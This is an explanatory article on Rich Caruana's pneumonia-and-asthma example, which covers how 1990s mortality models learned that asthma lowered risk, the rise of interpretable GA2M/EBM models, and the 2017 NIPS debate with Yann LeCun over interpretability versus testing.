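# Rich Caruana's pneumonia and asthma example in the debate over interpretable machine learning

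## What did the pneumonia models learn about asthma, and why was the neural network not used?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several machine learning programs on past records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program produced the rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die than other patients. The rule fitted the hospital records, but it was dangerous because the asthmatics had probably survived thanks to faster and more intensive treatment. A hospital that trusted the rule might have stopped giving them that treatment.

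Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, built neural networks for the project at Carnegie Mellon University and later moved to Microsoft Research. He has used the episode ever since to argue that people must be able to read a model before anyone uses it on patients. A model is *interpretable*, or "intelligible" in Caruana's word, if a person can read and check its workings directly. A *black-box* model is one whose learned rules nobody can read by inspecting it. Researchers still disagree about how strongly the example supports interpretable models.

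### The project and its data

The Cost-Effective Health Care project brought together machine-learning researchers and doctors who studied pneumonia, from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) estimated that pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 and cost $3 billion. Some of those patients were in little danger and could have taken antibiotics at home, which would have been cheaper and more comfortable, but it was difficult to know which ones.

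*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the group's intended tool, a model that doctors would consult when unsure whether to admit a patient. Ideally, it would be simple enough to work through on a sheet of paper. The clinicians were much more concerned about sending home a patient who then died than about wasting money by admitting a healthy one, so they wanted deaths among the patients labelled low-risk to stay at about 1%.

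The main dataset covered 14,199 adult inpatients treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states in 1987 and 1988. It included 46 findings from the start of each patient's stay, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. It also recorded whether each patient died, as about 11% did. It had no data on patients whom doctors had sent home.

The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and kept the other 4,352 for a *held-out test*, which measures a model's performance on records from the same source that were not used to train it. A model that has merely memorised its training cases does badly on such a test.

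They compared eight methods, three of which are relevant here. Logistic regression, the usual statistical method in medicine, gives each finding a weight, adds up the weighted findings and turns the total into a probability. A rule-based learner searches the records for if-then statements that predict the outcome. A neural network passes the findings through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the output is close to the recorded outcomes. The network in the 1997 comparison had about 600 connection strengths, none of which individually corresponds to a medical claim that a doctor could check. Cooper and colleagues already saw this as a weakness, and wrote that it is hard to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned and hard to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

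### How far ahead the network was

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the main published account of the episode, came two decades later. It measures the network's advantage by *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The paper reports that on one pneumonia dataset the network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset of 14,199 inpatients, the network led by only about 0.02.

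The bigger gap needs careful interpretation. It matches the results that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which used a separate group of 2,287 patients, some of whom had recovered at home. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But the models in that study were predicting "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some emergency admissions to intensive care, and 57% of the dire outcomes in the test group did not involve death. Oddly, logistic regression's score also fell from 0.829 with 800 training cases to 0.774 with the full 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The rule-based learner scored 0.851, and the difference from the network's score was not statistically significant.

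The winning network was a *multitask* network, trained to predict related facts, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay, along with the outcome of interest. Training on these additional tasks improved its main prediction. In *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995) had reported that this technique and a companion method improved the accuracy of networks on pneumonia risk by 10–50%.

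The neural network's lead is harder to determine for the 14,199 inpatients. The table that Caruana and colleagues cite for the figure of 0.02 has no row for a neural network. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues had tested a simpler network and used a different measure, the death rate among patients whom a model predicted to survive. The rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other, and none differed reliably from that of logistic regression. They calculated that a future study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to show such a difference. The team therefore lost rather little accuracy by not using the network for patients like these.

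### The asthma rule

Richard Ambrosino, a medical informatics researcher at Pittsburgh, worked on the rule-based learner. Most of its rules looked sensible. One predicted low risk for a patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, and another predicted high risk when systolic blood pressure fell below 60. Caruana (2017) recounted in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that "one night" the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

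The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death seemed strange even without medical training, and the computer scientists took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. By Caruana's account, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, and said that pneumonia patients with asthma had probably been admitted straight to hospital, or possibly even to intensive care. These patients probably also watch their breathing more closely than other people and seek help sooner. Early arrival and aggressive treatment could have pushed their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

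That explanation is a hedged guess by well-informed people. Caruana and colleagues omit the hedges in their 2015 paper, writing that asthmatics "usually were admitted not only to the hospital but directly to the ICU". Neither account gives the number of asthmatics in intensive care or measures how quickly they arrived. Every patient in the main dataset was in hospital, so earlier arrival or more intensive care has to explain the pattern there, not admission alone.

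The story does not appear in the papers from the 1990s. Ambrosino and colleagues in 1995 and Cooper and colleagues in 1997 list asthma among the inputs, but neither group reports a rule about it. The night, the meeting and the doctors' answer all come from Caruana's later accounts. The omission is not very suspicious, because Ambrosino and colleagues were presenting a method and deliberately played down their results. The rule sets were also long, with 90 to 427 rules in the 1997 study, so somebody had to spot one odd rule among many. The pattern is better supported than the anecdote, because Caruana's group found it again in the same 14,199 patients in 2015, using a different kind of model. The doctors' explanation has no comparable support.

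### How a true pattern gives bad advice

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if they went home untreated, 8% die in intensive care, and 11% of all other pneumonia patients die. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send every asthmatic to intensive care, and the records include only the 8% death rate for asthmatics. A model trained on those records will rank asthmatics as safer than other patients, which is correct as a description of the records.

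If a hospital used the model to decide who could go home, it would send asthmatics home first. Without the intensive care that had been keeping them alive, their risk of death would return to 20%, and 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 80.

The trouble is that the model estimates one quantity and the hospital needs another:

- the model estimates P(death | asthma, the care asthmatics usually get);
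- the decision depends on P(death | asthma, sent home).

More records of the same kind make the first estimate more precise but leave the second unknown. Testing on held-out patients does not reveal the error either. Those patients went to the same hospitals and got the same care, so about 8% of the asthmatics among them died too, and the model scores well for predicting that rate. Such a pattern is a *treatment effect in the data*, meaning that it comes from the care patients received and not from how dangerous their condition is when untreated.

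The Pittsburgh researchers had already described the general problem in print. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model built on inpatients alone assumes that people who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption and explained that collecting ideal data would be unethical, because researchers would have to assign patients to home or hospital at random, including some severely ill people whom no doctor would send home. If the doctors were right about asthma, the assumption fails badly for patients who have it.

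Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to forecast deaths to set prices. Asthmatics will keep getting intensive care whatever the insurer predicts, so a model that rates them as low-risk is useful to the insurer. The same model becomes dangerous when its predictions determine the care patients get.

### The decision against the network

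The project aimed at a clinical trial, and the network was a strong candidate because it was the most accurate model. But the team reasoned that if the rule-based learner had picked up the asthma pattern, so had the network. Caruana and colleagues call this certain, though Caruana (2017) wrote only "probably" in a set of slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. None of these accounts reports a direct check, which would simply mean running the same patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks.

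The team knew ways to repair the fault. They could retrain the network without asthmatic patients or remove the asthma variable from the data. They could also relabel every asthmatic in the training records as a death, which would raise the predicted risk but confuse intensive care with death. These fixes are crude, and Caruana later told an audience that removing variables does not solve the problem. Other findings, such as wheezing, would presumably carry much of the same information.

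Caruana and colleagues write that the team thought the asthma fault could be fixed, but rejected the network because it might contain similar faults that they had no way of noticing. The network was more accurate than the rules, so it might have found patterns that the rules had missed, and some of those might also have been treatment effects. They give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment and so die less often, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend against admitting them to hospital. Pregnancy is not among the 46 findings in the main dataset, though it appears in the smaller one. Anyone who thinks of pregnancy can test a network for it, but the team was worried about patterns that nobody thinks to test for. A list of rules has an advantage here because a reader can notice an absurd rule without looking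 for it.

This reasoning, too, survives only in Caruana's later accounts. The 2005 paper, which he co-authored, argues instead for seeking the highest possible predictive performance, and it estimates that the network could save nearly $1.5 billion a year in hospital costs. By the network's predictions, 394 of the 686 test patients could have stayed at home, including 132 who had been in hospital. The paper explicitly assumes that these 132 would have done just as well at home. It does not bring up asthma, and the practical obstacle it mentions is that hospitals did not yet keep the necessary data in electronic form. This does not contradict Caruana's story, because the dataset was a different one that included outpatients, and neither the logistic regression nor the rules fitted to the full training set used asthma as a variable. But it suggests that the lesson looked less settled in 2005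 than it does in his talks from 2017.

The team went ahead with logistic regression instead. The method suited the clinic in any case: from the same 14,199 inpatients, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, derived a points score that sorts patients into five classes of risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the logistic regression model had learned that asthma lowers risk just as the rules had. The difference lay in how easily a person could find the fault and correct it. Logistic regression works in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

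log-odds of death = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a finding and each b is its weight. Asthma is a single x, equal to 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. With the invented figures above, and all other findings equal, its weight would be about −0.35, which lowers the predicted risk from 11% to 8%. Any doctor can see in the model that the weight is negative. Setting it to zero makes the model ignore asthma, and setting it to about +0.70 raises an asthmatic's predicted risk to the true 20%. Caruana and colleagues describe changing the negative weight to zero or to a positive number. A doctor has to choose the new weight, because the 20% never appears in the records.

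## How does a GA2M reveal and repair the asthma effect?

Logistic regression let the Pittsburgh team correct the asthma fault by changing one number, but with a single weight per finding, the predicted log-odds can only rise or fall in a straight line. A straight line does not fit the risk from body temperature, because pneumonia patients with a very low temperature and patients with a very high fever are both in more danger than those in between. The team therefore asked doctors to divide each measurement into ranges by hand, with ten ranges for age. When Caruana and colleagues later trained one of their newer models on these ranges, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than with the raw measurements.

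The newer model replaces each weight with a curve. A model that adds up one curve per input is a *generalized additive model*, or GAM, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented in the 1980s. A *GA2M* is a GAM that also has a small number of terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- y is the outcome, 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. E[y] is its expected value for a patient with these findings, which is simply the probability of death.
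- g is the link function, which converts that probability to the scale on which the terms add up. Here the scale is log-odds.
- β₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient.
- xⱼ is one input, such as age, and fⱼ is its curve, which gives an amount of log-odds for each possible value. The first Σ adds these amounts over all the inputs.
- fᵢⱼ is a surface over two inputs, which a person can view as a heat map. The second Σ adds the values of the selected pairs.

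To make a prediction by hand, a doctor would read the heights of each curve and surface at the patient's values, add them to the baseline and convert the total to a probability. Logistic regression is the special case of a GA2M in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces.

A GA2M includes pairwise terms because some effects are not additive. In the pneumonia data, cancer is associated with the highest risk in the youngest patients and a lower risk in older ones, while among patients without cancer the risk rises with age. A model that only adds a fixed amount for cancer to an age curve cannot reproduce this pattern.

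### Training the curves

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) compared the existing ways of fitting a GAM and found that gradient boosting with very small decision trees was the most accurate. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) then added terms for pairs of features and named the result GA2M.

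Boosting builds each curve out of many small corrections. The software starts with the same prediction for everyone and computes the residuals, which are the gaps between the recorded outcomes and the current predictions. It then takes one input, such as age, and fits a tree that splits the patients at one or a few ages and gives each group a correction that narrows the gaps. It adds this correction to the age curve, does the same for each of the other inputs, and then returns to age. Each tree in this stage uses only one input, so the age corrections add up to a curve that depends only on age, which a person can draw as one graph. Ordinary boosted trees mix several inputs within a tree, so the resulting model can't be drawn as one curve per input.

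Once the curves stop improving, the software freezes them and looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. The 46 pneumonia inputs make 1,035 pairs, too many to fit each one carefully, so Lou and colleagues devised a shortcut called FAST. For each pair, it makes one cut on each input, which sorts the patients into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries the possible cut positions and scores the pair by the smallest squared error it can reach. On 10,000 artificial records with 11 true interactions, FAST put ten of them at the top of its ranking. The run took about ten seconds, while the slowest of the accurate rival methods needed almost a week.

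The researchers then fit a surface for each of the best k pairs, using the same kind of boosting. They choose k by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training data and keeping the number of pairs that gives the best predictions on the held-back part.

Two more steps, bagging and centring, make the graphs easier to read. Bagging means training the model many times on random resamples of the patients and averaging the results. Caruana and colleagues used 100 resamples for pneumonia and drew error bars from how much the curves varied. Wide bars indicate that few patients support that part of the curve. Centring shifts every term so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjusts the baseline so that the average prediction equals the recorded death rate. A value above zero then means higher risk than average, and a value below zero means lower risk. Centring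 also allows any single term to be removed without changing the average log-odds.

### The pneumonia model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues used the 14,199 inpatients from the 1990s project and kept the same training and test split. They selected ten pairs of features by cross-validation, bringing the model to 56 terms. The methods they compared it with included random forests, which average many large trees, and LogitBoost, a form of boosted trees.

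| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| Random forests | no | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | no | 0.849 |
| GAM | yes | 0.854 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.858 |

The readable models did slightly better. The comparison has no neural network, so we cannot tell from it whether a GA2M would have matched the network that the team turned down in the 1990s. It also rests on a single division of the patients. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on the same records with five random divisions. A GAM of the same design without pairs averaged 0.853 and boosted trees 0.848, and each figure varied by 0.006 to 0.008 between runs. That is close to a tie, so choosing the readable model meant little or no loss of accuracy on these records.

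Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs. The GA2M scored 0.783 and LogitBoost scored 0.784. The GA2M had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, so they listed the terms that mattered most for individual patients.

In the pneumonia model, asthma has its own graph with two values, and the value for patients with asthma is below zero. This is the pattern the rule-based learner had found two decades earlier. In their graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appear to protect people from dying of pneumonia, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that treatment explains this too. They write that the 1990s project had not recognised either pattern. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana adds heart disease and an obstructed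 airway to the list.

These extra terms support Caruana's argument better than asthma does. The team had feared that the neural network contained faults nobody would think to test for, and anyone who looked through the graphs could see some likely candidates in the same data. These faults are only suspected, however, and the 2015 paper calls for further investigation before anyone edits the terms.

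The age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, climbs slowly to 66 and then steeply, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Going from the bottom to the top multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. Risk jumps slightly at 67 and 86 and appears to fall after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 could reflect retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance, and that the jump at 86 might mean doctors treat patients over 85 differently or might be an accident of the fitting. They think the fall after 100 is probably not real, because very few patients were that old.

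Some graphs reflect how the data were recorded more than they reflect the patients. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, so the researchers checked the data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

### Repairing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues print the asthma term as a small graph, so a worked example needs a number from elsewhere: Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimate from the same records that asthma cuts the odds of death by 20%. Take a patient who is average in every other respect. The death rate in the data is 10.86%, which is odds of 0.122, or −2.105 in log-odds. Cutting the odds by 20% means adding ln(0.8), or −0.223. An editor then has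 three options:

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| left as learned (−0.223) | −2.328 | 8.9% |
| set to zero | −2.105 | 10.9% |
| sign reversed (+0.223) | −1.882 | 13.2% |

(Centring would also give patients without asthma a tiny positive value, which the example ignores.)

The edit takes seconds and leaves the other 55 terms unchanged, but the arithmetic gives no basis for choosing the new value, which has to come from medical judgement or other data. Setting the term to zero implies that asthma makes no difference to the risk from pneumonia, which the doctors did not believe. Reversing the sign moves the risk in the direction they expected, but the size of the original drop reflects how well the treatment worked, and there is no reason to expect the added risk without treatment to be the same size. In the invented example from the previous section,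 where 20% of untreated asthmatics die, even the reversed term would be far too low.

A good repair will probably lower the AUC slightly, because the test patients also received the care that made asthma look safe.

Caruana advises keeping every suspect input, including asthma, during training to "let model become as biased as it can be", and editing the model afterwards. With asthma included, most of its effect should appear in the term labelled asthma. If the column is deleted before training, some of the effect shifts into the curves for related inputs such as wheezing, where a reader is much less likely to recognise it.

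Editing the asthma term alone probably won't remove all of the effect. Training cycles through every input in turn, so a pattern tends to be split among correlated inputs. The chronic lung disease term may therefore reflect some of the benefit of intensive care even when the model includes asthma, and a careful editor would examine the related terms together.

### How far to trust a curve

A GA2M's graphs show exactly how it computes a prediction, but they are much weaker evidence about why patients live or die. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the models are based on correlation, and that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the other graphs. They argue that the graphs still let people notice and investigate questions that a black box would have hidden, which is a fair description of the asthma case.

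Inspecting a GA2M's graphs works best when a pattern is odd enough to notice. Suppose treatment halves the risk from a very dangerous condition but leaves it above average. The graph would still show a raised risk, as doctors expect, but it would badly understate the danger to a patient who went home untreated.

A harder problem is that two GAMs can be equally accurate but have different graphs. Chang, Caruana and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the four best kinds differed by at most 0.002, but their graphs sometimes contradicted each other. On records of criminal defendants in Florida, one GAM showed almost no effect of race on the prediction of reoffending, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong effect. Race is correlated with other inputs, so a model can predict about as well by relying on those instead. The GAM with the flat race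 graph was trained by always updating whichever input helped most next, so it made little use of the weaker ones. The standard version, which is trained on each input in turn, did show an effect of race.

A curve also depends on which shapes the method can fit. In a set of intensive care records, somebody had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. The patients with missing values were mostly healthier, so the recorded risk drops sharply at 332. Tree-based curves showed the drop, but splines, which are smooth curves, could not, and they distorted the risk from 300 to 600. However, when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based GAMs added sudden jumps that weren't in it.

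Chang and colleagues reasonably conclude that tree-based GAMs are the most trustworthy kind overall, but the design Caruana uses did not do best on every test. In a test of recovering known curves from simulated pneumonia outcomes, its worst-case score was 40 out of 100, compared with 60 for another tree-based GAM and 64 for a method that favours flat steps. I would not put much weight on a small jump such as the one at age 86. The asthma term is safer, because an input with only two values has no curve to get wrong, and the effect has the same direction in the rules, logistic regression and the GA2M.

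The method also needs inputs that are meaningful on their own. A doctor can interpret a graph of risk against age, but not one of risk against the brightness of a single X-ray pixel, because what an image shows depends on thousands of pixels together. Raw text poses the same problem. The pneumonia data included X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lungs, only because a person had already examined the images and recorded what they showed. For images, researchers need other kinds of interpretable model.

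### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues begin their 2015 paper by saying that people must often trade off accuracy against intelligibility, and they present the GA2M as a way to avoid much of this. Earlier results from Lou and colleagues are consistent with that claim. On five yes-or-no prediction tasks, adding pairwise terms to a plain GAM cut its error by 19% on average, while using random forests instead cut it by 21%. The difference was larger on a letter-recognition task, where the GA2M got 8.6% of cases wrong and random forests got 6.2% wrong.

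Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calling it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs. She argues partly from her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results made it possible to find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more. The zeros in the heart-rate column are a problem of this kind.

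The claim became easier to test when Microsoft released the method as free software. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) call it the *Explainable Boosting Machine*, or EBM, and report accuracy comparable to random forests and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. EBMs train somewhat more slowly but predict very fast, because each prediction only requires looking up values and adding them. By 2022 Caruana had written in his slides that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was "no longer true for tabular data", meaning data in rows and columns like the pneumonia records.

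EBMs still compare fairly well with boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets, and EBMs have the best average rank. On the 24 real-world datasets, the boosted-tree program LightGBM has a slightly higher average AUC than EBMs, 0.9094 against 0.9080. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs beat XGBoost on a set of tasks with numerical outcomes, after a black-box model helped choose which interactions to include.

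The strongest competitors are now *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained in advance on many other tables so that they can make predictions for a new one with little or no further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 carefully chosen datasets that ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 2103 for the foundation model of that name and 1402 for XGBoost at its best settings. That comparison does not include EBMs, but in a TabArena ranking of 99 methods and settings in *TabAbax* (2026), the best EBM entry has an average rank of about 65. The best of the 99 on each dataset had an error about 16% lower than the EBM's, on average. Reducing the error by that much would raise an AUC of 0.858 to about 0.88.

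Averaged over many tabular datasets, a readable model does now lose some accuracy, but it may lose none on a particular medical problem. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests an EBM on 88,413 survey respondents, where it scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for a foundation model called TabICL and 0.8439 for the best boosted trees. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score everyone, and TabICL took about 19 minutes. The average loss doesn't refute Rudin's claim, because she denies only that the trade-off is inevitable. Caruana's 2022 slogan is too strong as a general statement, but in the same slides he gives better advice, which is to train an EBM and some black boxes on the data at hand and compare them.

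## What did the two sides argue at NIPS 2017?

On 7 December 2017, Caruana publicly debated Yann LeCun over whether good test results are enough to justify using a black-box model when it predicts better than a readable one. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook at the time and later shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

The two sides met at a symposium in Long Beach, California, during NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists the symposium's five organisers, including Caruana and Patrice Simard, another of the debaters. In NIPS's programme entry, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the organisers announced a moderated debate with follow-up questions. They took a side in the same entry, writing that ordinary black-box models "will not suffice" for self-driving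 cars because engineers need to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes. But they also invited papers that argued against interpretability. One attendee put the audience at more than 3,000.

Caruana and Simard argued for the motion that interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and LeCun argued against it. The official listing, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names only those three, but Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites the debate with a fourth participant, the machine-learning researcher Kilian Weinberger. A recording exists, and several people posted brief reactions online. These second-hand accounts mostly cover Caruana and LeCun and don't show what Simard and Weinberger argued. They confirm that Caruana raised the asthma case, but not how much of the debate was about it.

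Earlier that week, Ali Rahimi had made a related argument while accepting an award for past research. He compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers often use methods without knowing why they work. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong, arguing that in the history of technology, working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. An attendee's *My NIPS write up* treats the two disputes as one, about whether researchers need to understand their models or only to reduce errors on new data. The disputes differ somewhat, because Rahimi wanted a better theory of how learning methods work in general, while Caruana wanted doctors to be able to check a particular trained model.

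### Caruana's case for reading the model

According to the viewers' accounts, Caruana's main point was that ordinary testing misses some faults, which people can find only if they can read the model. He had laid out the reasoning in a conference talk that February, where he wrote that the asthma rule showed that high accuracy on test patients was not a good enough reason to trust the pneumonia network.

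The GAM later revealed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which strengthens his case. The rule-based learner had produced no rules about either, and Caruana believes the network had learned both. If the team had fixed the network's treatment of asthma in the 1990s and put the network into use, the other two faults would probably have remained. Inspecting one model is therefore a poor way to find the faults in another, even when both learn from the same patients.

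Caruana wrote that the new GAM was as accurate as the best networks his team had trained on the pneumonia data, though he gave no figures. He was therefore not asking hospitals to accept worse predictions, at least for pneumonia. The motion is harder to defend for tasks such as image recognition, where the most accurate models are usually black boxes.

Hidden faults turn up in those tasks too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) supports Caruana's side by arguing that advanced AI systems often solve problems in unexpected and not very meaningful ways, and that people tend not to notice unless they interpret the systems. Shen describes an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because spoons were common in the training photographs of the sauce. Test photographs from the same collection would contain many spoons too,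 so the classifier could score well on them and still fail in a kitchen where there was no spoon near the sauce.

### LeCun's case for testing

LeCun compared models to medicines. Researchers test a drug in stages, starting with animals, and they stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug is clearly working. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, a hospital should trust a model because it has done well in careful trials, even if no one can explain it. In response to the asthma example, LeCun reportedly conceded only that people have to test carefully.

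LeCun could fairly say that a held-out test on inpatients was the wrong test for deciding whom to send home, and that the remedy was a better test. A model that makes sense to the people reading it can also fail in practice. Shen compares trusting a model on inspection alone to approving a drug on theoretical grounds without a trial, and quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a program he had "only proved" correct and had not tried.

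Shen also makes a more formal argument for testing, based on three levels of access to a model. At level 1, people know that the model exists but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it whenever they like on any data, and at level 3 they can also see how it works inside. Shen defines trusting a model as predicting that it will behave as required. Anyone with level 2 access can gather evidence about its behaviour, so Shen concludes that level 3 is unnecessary in principle. Doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually learn to trust the device.

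LeCun still held this view in December 2023, when he said in a discussion of medical AI that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is", according to Cassan's summary in *AI in Healthcare* for Nabla, the company that hosted the event. He added that human decisions aren't fully explainable either, and that passengers trust a taxi driver without an explanation of how the driver's brain works.

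In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the symposium, Lipton (2017) had already answered the point about human decisions. People's explanations may be incomplete or even dishonest, but hardly anyone who dismisses them stops asking other people to explain what they do. Lipton noted that every speaker at the conference could say why they had submitted a paper and how that had led to a trip to California. The taxi example also supports LeCun's argument less than he suggests, since a passenger can ask the driver why the car has left the usual route.

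A more practical weakness of LeCun's argument is that it doesn't support hospitals' use of models that haven't been through the kind of trials he has in mind. In the same 2023 discussion, Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, agreed that accuracy and benefit to patients matter more than explanation, but complained that many of the algorithms cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration lacked solid evidence.

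### Would a trial have caught the asthma fault?

Shen's framework shows where the ordinary test went wrong. Shen argues that before people trust a model, they should write a *contract* stating what they are trusting it to do and for which patients. If they have plenty of data that match the contract, they can measure the model's performance directly. Otherwise they have to infer it from other evidence. Shen gives the example of developers who tested early medical models on patients from one hospital and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another.

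The pneumonia contract concerned patients who might be sent home, so no held-out sample of inpatients could match it. A staged trial would also have had trouble. In a cautious first stage, doctors would treat patients as usual without seeing the model's predictions, and researchers would compare those predictions with the outcomes. This would be safe, but it would repeat the original mistake, because asthmatics would still get the treatment that made them look low-risk. The fault could show up only once the predictions began to change patients' care, when it could also harm them.

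Even then, the researchers might not recognise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial sends home 1,000 patients whom the model gives a 1% risk of death, and that 50 of them have asthma. The prediction is correct for the other 950, but 10% of the asthmatics die without hospital care. About 15 patients would then die, compared with the 10 the model predicted. Chance alone would produce 15 or more deaths about one time in twelve, so the researchers might attribute the excess to chance.

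Counting the asthmatics separately would make the problem obvious. The model predicts 0.5 deaths among the 50 asthmatics, but five die, which would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 trials. A careful trial could therefore catch the fault, as LeCun's argument requires, but only if the researchers broke down the results by asthma, and four or five more patients would die than the model predicted. A trial in which doctors could overrule the model would be safer, since they already knew that asthma was dangerous, but they would be less likely to overrule it when a pattern surprised them less.

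### Would reading the model have caught it?

A doctor can read the 46 single-input graphs of the pneumonia GA2M before any patient is at risk, and without records of asthmatics who went home. Shen denies that interpretability is necessary but grants it three advantages that fit this case well: it can work with little or no new data, it can help before anyone has defined precisely what the model must do, and it is especially good at revealing reasons for distrust. One absurd term can be enough reason to reject a model, but a doctor who finds only sensible terms still hasn't shown that it works.

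However, the team could probably have found the asthma fault without reading a model. They could have changed one finding at a time for every patient in the data and averaged the change in the network's predicted risk. With 46 findings, this would have been a small job even in the 1990s, and a doctor looking through the results would probably have spotted asthma and perhaps chest pain too. The method needs only level 2 access. It also answers part of the team's worry about patterns that nobody thinks to test for, because the software can try every input without anyone suspecting it first.

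Probing gives a less complete picture than a GA2M's graphs. In a neural network, the effect of asthma can depend on all of a patient's other findings, so the average effect may hide a group of patients for whom it is much larger or reversed. In a GA2M, the effect of asthma is one fixed amount plus any interactions in the few selected pairs, and a reader can see all of it. This advantage is smaller for models with thousands of terms, such as the one Caruana's group built for readmissions.

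The sides also differ on how to repair a model. Shen thinks that retraining a black box with extra data or a changed objective has largely replaced editing models by hand. For asthma, the extra data would have to include asthmatics who did not receive the usual care. Without such data, someone could add a penalty that raised the network's predicted risk for asthmatics, but choosing the size of the penalty would take the same medical guesswork as editing a GA2M, and it would be harder to see what else had changed.

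Reading a model also fails if the reader doesn't notice anything wrong, and people may be worse at this than Caruana's story suggests. Shen cites experiments in which people trusted transparent models too much, sometimes relying on them more than on better-performing black boxes. They were also less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes. Older research on automation found that when people learned why a system had made an error, they trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

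These results count against the idea that making a model readable automatically makes it safer to use. They are less of a problem for what the Pittsburgh team did, because the experiments concern people who rely on a model's predictions. The Pittsburgh computer scientists read a list of rules before anyone used them and took an odd one to specialists. A hospital that wanted the benefit Caruana describes would need to organise that kind of review. Just showing busy doctors the graphs alongside each prediction could make them trust the predictions too much.

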